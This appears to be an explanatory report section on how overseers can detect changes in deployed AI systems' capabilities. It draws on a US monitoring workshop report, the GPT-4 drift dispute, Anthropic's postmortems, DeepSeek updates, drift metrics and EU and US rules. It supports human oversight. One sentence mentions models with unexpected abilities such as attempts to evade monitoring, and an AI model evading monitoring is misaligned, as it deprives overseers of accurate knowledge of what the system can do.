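Rao and colleagues give the broadest picture of current practice in their US government report. In April and May 2025, they held one workshop with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 people from across the AI industry and research. They also reviewed 87 papers. The table below sorts their findings into their six categories, and its last column applies each category to a radiology system that has learned tax law.

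| Category | Main question | What it might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Nothing, if the reports stay as good |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Nothing, unless speed or cost changes |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and high in quality for its users? | Staff asking it about tax |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | New kinds of misuse, if testers look outside radiology |
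| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Use outside its approved purpose |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Probably nothing |

No category is about growth in knowledge. The definition of functionality monitoring includes measuring capabilities, so it could cover gains, but the difficulties practitioners described under it mostly concern decline. One practitioner, for example, asked how to detect that a model has become stale. The passages closest to describing wider knowledge are a cited warning about "new implicit capabilities" that people discover only after release, and a discussion of unexpected abilities that affect security, such as attempts to evade monitoring.

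These categories reflect what practitioners said and published up to June 2025. Some companies may track gains privately.

Several gaps that Rao and colleagues identify would also make gains harder to detect. Practitioners lack agreed baselines, systematic tools for comparing models, and thresholds for how far a result can move before someone reviews it. Long-term tracking requires extra logging, and one participant said it was unclear what to do once a monitor finds an anomaly. Thresholds could easily work in both directions, so that a 10-point rise or fall triggers a review. But this would detect widening only if the tests included subjects outside the declared domain.

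### Changed behavior read as changed ability

A 2023 dispute shows how easily a monitor can mistake a change in a model's usual answers for a new ability. Users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and the company denied having changed its models significantly after release (The Decoder, *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*). Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the claim in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first edition of the paper, they asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

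The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% without doing any arithmetic. When they tried numbers that were not prime, they found that GPT-4 had mostly switched from answering "prime" to answering "not prime", and GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. An overseer looking for new knowledge could have mistaken GPT-3.5's 79-point rise for a large gain in mathematical ability.

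The paper's coding test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added an equal number of non-primes to their test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, which they attribute partly to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. The system had become worse at the task under that prompt, but it had not necessarily lost any knowledge. OpenAI still offered both dated versions, so critics could rerun the comparison with better questions.

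### Faults that a developer's own tests missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 5 | About 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 start going to servers configured for very long inputs |
| August 25–26 | Two further faults begin to affect how some models choose tokens |
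| August 29 | A routine change to how the company spreads traffic sends more requests to the wrong servers |
| August 31 | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| September 2–12 | Anthropic reverses the two later faults and begins to roll out a fix for the first |

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but the company could not distinguish these reports from ordinary variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations did not show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

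The first fault was initially too rare for an ordinary test to reveal. If testers had sent 400 questions through the service at random, about three would have reached the wrong servers. In real traffic, however, follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first request, so one tester might have seen the fault repeatedly while another never saw it.

One of the later faults could have made a repair look like learning. It sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration, so a model could give a wrong answer even when its weights assigned the right one the highest probability. If an overseer had recorded the reference version's answers while the fault was active, the right answers that returned after the repair would have looked like new knowledge. Rerunning the reference version alongside the current one on the same servers can reveal this error, which saved answers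 can't.

Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run them continuously on the live service. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, since their reports had helped isolate the faults. An overseer looking for gains in a system's knowledge can't rely on user reports in the same way. A radiologist has a reason to complain about a garbled report, but won't notice that the system can answer tax questions without asking one, and may be pleased with a good answer and not report it.

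### Changes outside the model

In spring 2026, a second series of complaints was about Claude Code, a programming assistant built around Claude models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
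| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

The changes did not affect the API, which other software uses to access the models directly. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes an account affiliated with the company as saying that the models had not regressed. A test of the models alone would therefore have found nothing wrong, even though users of the product were getting worse results.

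Tests of the product can miss such changes too. The instruction about short answers passed several weeks of internal testing before release, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop for two models. The bug in idle sessions got past human and automated code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. Testers who opened a new session for every question could not have triggered it. Two unrelated changes, one of them an internal-only experiment, also made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

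Similar changes in the opposite direction could make a system's knowledge appear to have widened. If a supplier raises the reasoning effort from medium to high, the radiology system may score better on tax questions without having learned any tax law. If a supplier fixes a bug that deletes part of a conversation, the system can use more of what a doctor told it earlier. An overseer should record the effort setting, system prompt and software version with every test result, and run the reference version under the new settings before concluding that the model has learned something.

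Even frequent testing can miss small changes. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, one tracker runs 50 programming tasks a day directly in Claude Code. To be statistically significant, a change in its pass rate has to reach about 13.8 percentage points in one day, 4.8 points over 350 tasks or 2.3 points over 1,400. The short-answer instruction was active for only four days, or about 200 tasks, so the tracker could not have distinguished a 3-point drop or gain in that period from noise.

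### A gain that users noticed

Well-documented gains are rarer, but one occurred at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in February 2026. AAStocks' *DeepSeek Testing New Long-Text Model Structure With Unchanged API Service* reports that the company began testing a new model on its website and app on February 11. A day later, *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek新模型上下文達百萬級token，可處理超長文本* (2026), from the Hong Kong outlet etnet, reported that users had noticed the update. With web access off, the system could accurately report news from April 2025. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Expands Context Tenfold as Zhipu Rolls Out New Model* (2026) reports that its knowledge cutoff had moved from July 2024 to May 2025.

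The change was probably easy to notice because the model could now accept about a million tokens at once, up from 128,000. A monthly update that taught a radiology model some tax law might have no such visible sign.

Asking about recent news with web access off is a simple form of the repeated question test, and it rules out web search as the source of the answers. These news reports omit the questions, any score, and whether anyone put the same questions to the old model. Still, the old model's earlier cutoff makes new learning the most likely explanation. DeepSeek's system is general-purpose, with no declared domain, so this was a gain in knowledge but not widening in the strict sense.

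AAStocks reports that the website and app changed while the API stayed on version 3.2, so a tester who used only the API would have missed the change. AAStocks calls the change a "grey test", which means releasing an update to some users before others. If an update reaches 5% of accounts, a tester with one account has a 95% chance of missing it. The tester would need 59 accounts to have a 95% chance that at least one receives it, assuming that the company picks accounts independently.

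A model can change even when its name stays the same. An entry in DeepSeek's *Change Log* for July 31, 2026, announces a new release of V4-Flash with much stronger abilities as an agent. Developers call it with the same model name, `deepseek-v4-flash`, and the same method as before. A product that already used this name could therefore have received the new model without any change to its code, and an overseer who checked only the name would not have detected the change.

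The entry lists nine benchmark scores, mostly for programming and other agent tasks, but none measures the model's knowledge of separate subjects. An overseer can use such an entry to decide when to test, but still has to measure independently how broad the model's knowledge is. It would also help if the supplier reported a dated version number with each answer and kept old versions available.

### When users' questions change

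Many monitoring systems track user requests, because a model may perform badly on requests unlike those in its original tests. A change in the requests users send is called input drift. Rao and colleagues list drift detection among the main difficulties in functionality monitoring and cite research that treats changes in the data as one of the first things to detect.

A simple method sorts requests by subject and compares each subject's share with its share in an earlier month, using a score called the population stability index:

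index = sum over subjects of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The index is 0 if the shares are identical, and it grows as they diverge. Suppose the radiology system receives these requests:

| Subject | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 60% | 55% | 0.004 |
| Bones | 35% | 30% | 0.008 |
| Anything else | 5% | 15% | 0.110 |

The total is about 0.12. A common rule of thumb treats values between 0.1 and 0.25 as moderate drift, so this result would call for a closer look. But the calculation uses only the requests, not the answers. The hospital could get the same index by giving its billing staff access, even if the system's weights and documents had not changed.

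Drift can also distort scores that an overseer calculates from everyday use:

overall accuracy = sum over subjects of (share of requests × accuracy on that subject)

A system's overall accuracy and its number of correct answers outside its specialty can both change when its knowledge has not. Suppose the system answers 90% of radiology requests and 20% of other requests correctly. If the share of other requests rises from 5% to 15% and the total number of requests stays the same, overall accuracy falls from 86.5% to 79.5%, while the number of correct answers outside radiology triples.

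Real widening could be much harder to see in these figures. If the share of other requests stayed at 5% but accuracy on them rose from 20% to 60%, overall accuracy would rise by only 2 points, and the drift index would be 0. An overseer can distinguish a change in the system from a change in the requests by saving a sample of old requests, with patient details removed, and sending it to both versions.

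Input drift is still a useful clue about where to test. Staff may have started asking about tax because they found the system now answers such questions well. The drift can also come before the system learns anything about tax, since a supplier that retrains on the hospital's requests and corrections will soon be training on text about tax.

### Testing the system with its stores and tools

Tests of the model alone, such as probes and similarity scores, will show no change if a hospital adds a tax guide to its system's document store. They also won't detect lessons that a system writes into its memory, like those of the bank agent that Tablan and colleagues tested.

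Stores have one advantage for an overseer, which is that people can usually read them. Comparing this month's list of documents with last month's takes little effort and would reveal the tax guide immediately. It would not show whether the system can find the right page and use it, so a test of the whole system is still necessary:

1. Save the reference version as a complete system, including its weights, documents, memories, system prompt, tools and settings.
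2. Ask the questions through the same application and type of account that hospital staff use. If the system keeps a separate memory for each user, include several established accounts.
3. Use some new sessions and some long ones, including sessions that have been idle for more than an hour.
4. Record which documents, memories and tools the system used for each answer.
5. Restore the saved memories after each run, because a system that writes its own memories may store the test questions.

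If the score rises, testers can find the cause by combining the old and new models with the old and new stores. These are invented scores on tax questions:

| | Old stores | New stores |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 55% |
| New model | 30% | 70% |

With the old document stores, the new model scores no higher than the old one, so a test of the model alone would show no gain. The new stores raise the old model's score by 25 points and the new model's by 40. The extra 15 points suggest that the new model is better at finding or using the documents, a gain in skill rather than in stored facts. In either case, the complete system's knowledge has widened, because it can now answer tax questions that it could not answer before.

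Web search is harder to control because the results change from day to day even if the supplier changes nothing. Testers can save the pages a search returned and give them to both versions. This shows whether one version uses them better, but testers still need live search to measure what the system can do for its users.

### What EU and US rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers to monitor, after release, the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 72, they must collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already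 cover, which would probably include a radiology system classed as a medical device.

The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 exempts changes the provider specified and documented in the original assessment.

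Neither provision requires a general test of knowledge outside the intended purpose. The provider defines that purpose in its instructions and other documents, so a radiology system doesn't acquire a new purpose by learning tax law. Article 9 comes closer, because it requires providers to consider risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. If doctors are likely to ask the system about drug doses, a provider may have to examine that risk even though the system is meant only for drafting reports. But this duty is limited to misuse that someone can reasonably foresee, and unexpected knowledge could allow uses that nobody has considered.

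In the United States, the hospital's supplier could make its monthly updates under a predetermined change control plan. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. For each change, the protocol describes how the manufacturer will retrain the model, which data it will use, and what results the new version must achieve before release. The tests check whether the device remains safe and effective for that use. A manufacturer could therefore follow its plan exactly without ever testing the radiology model on unrelated subjects such as tax law.

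The guidance doesn't prevent a manufacturer from adding such questions. The plan could include a fixed set of tests outside radiology and require a review before release if the new version scores clearly higher on them than the reference version. The hospital could ask for the same condition in its contract, along with notice of changes to the model, documents, tools or system prompt.
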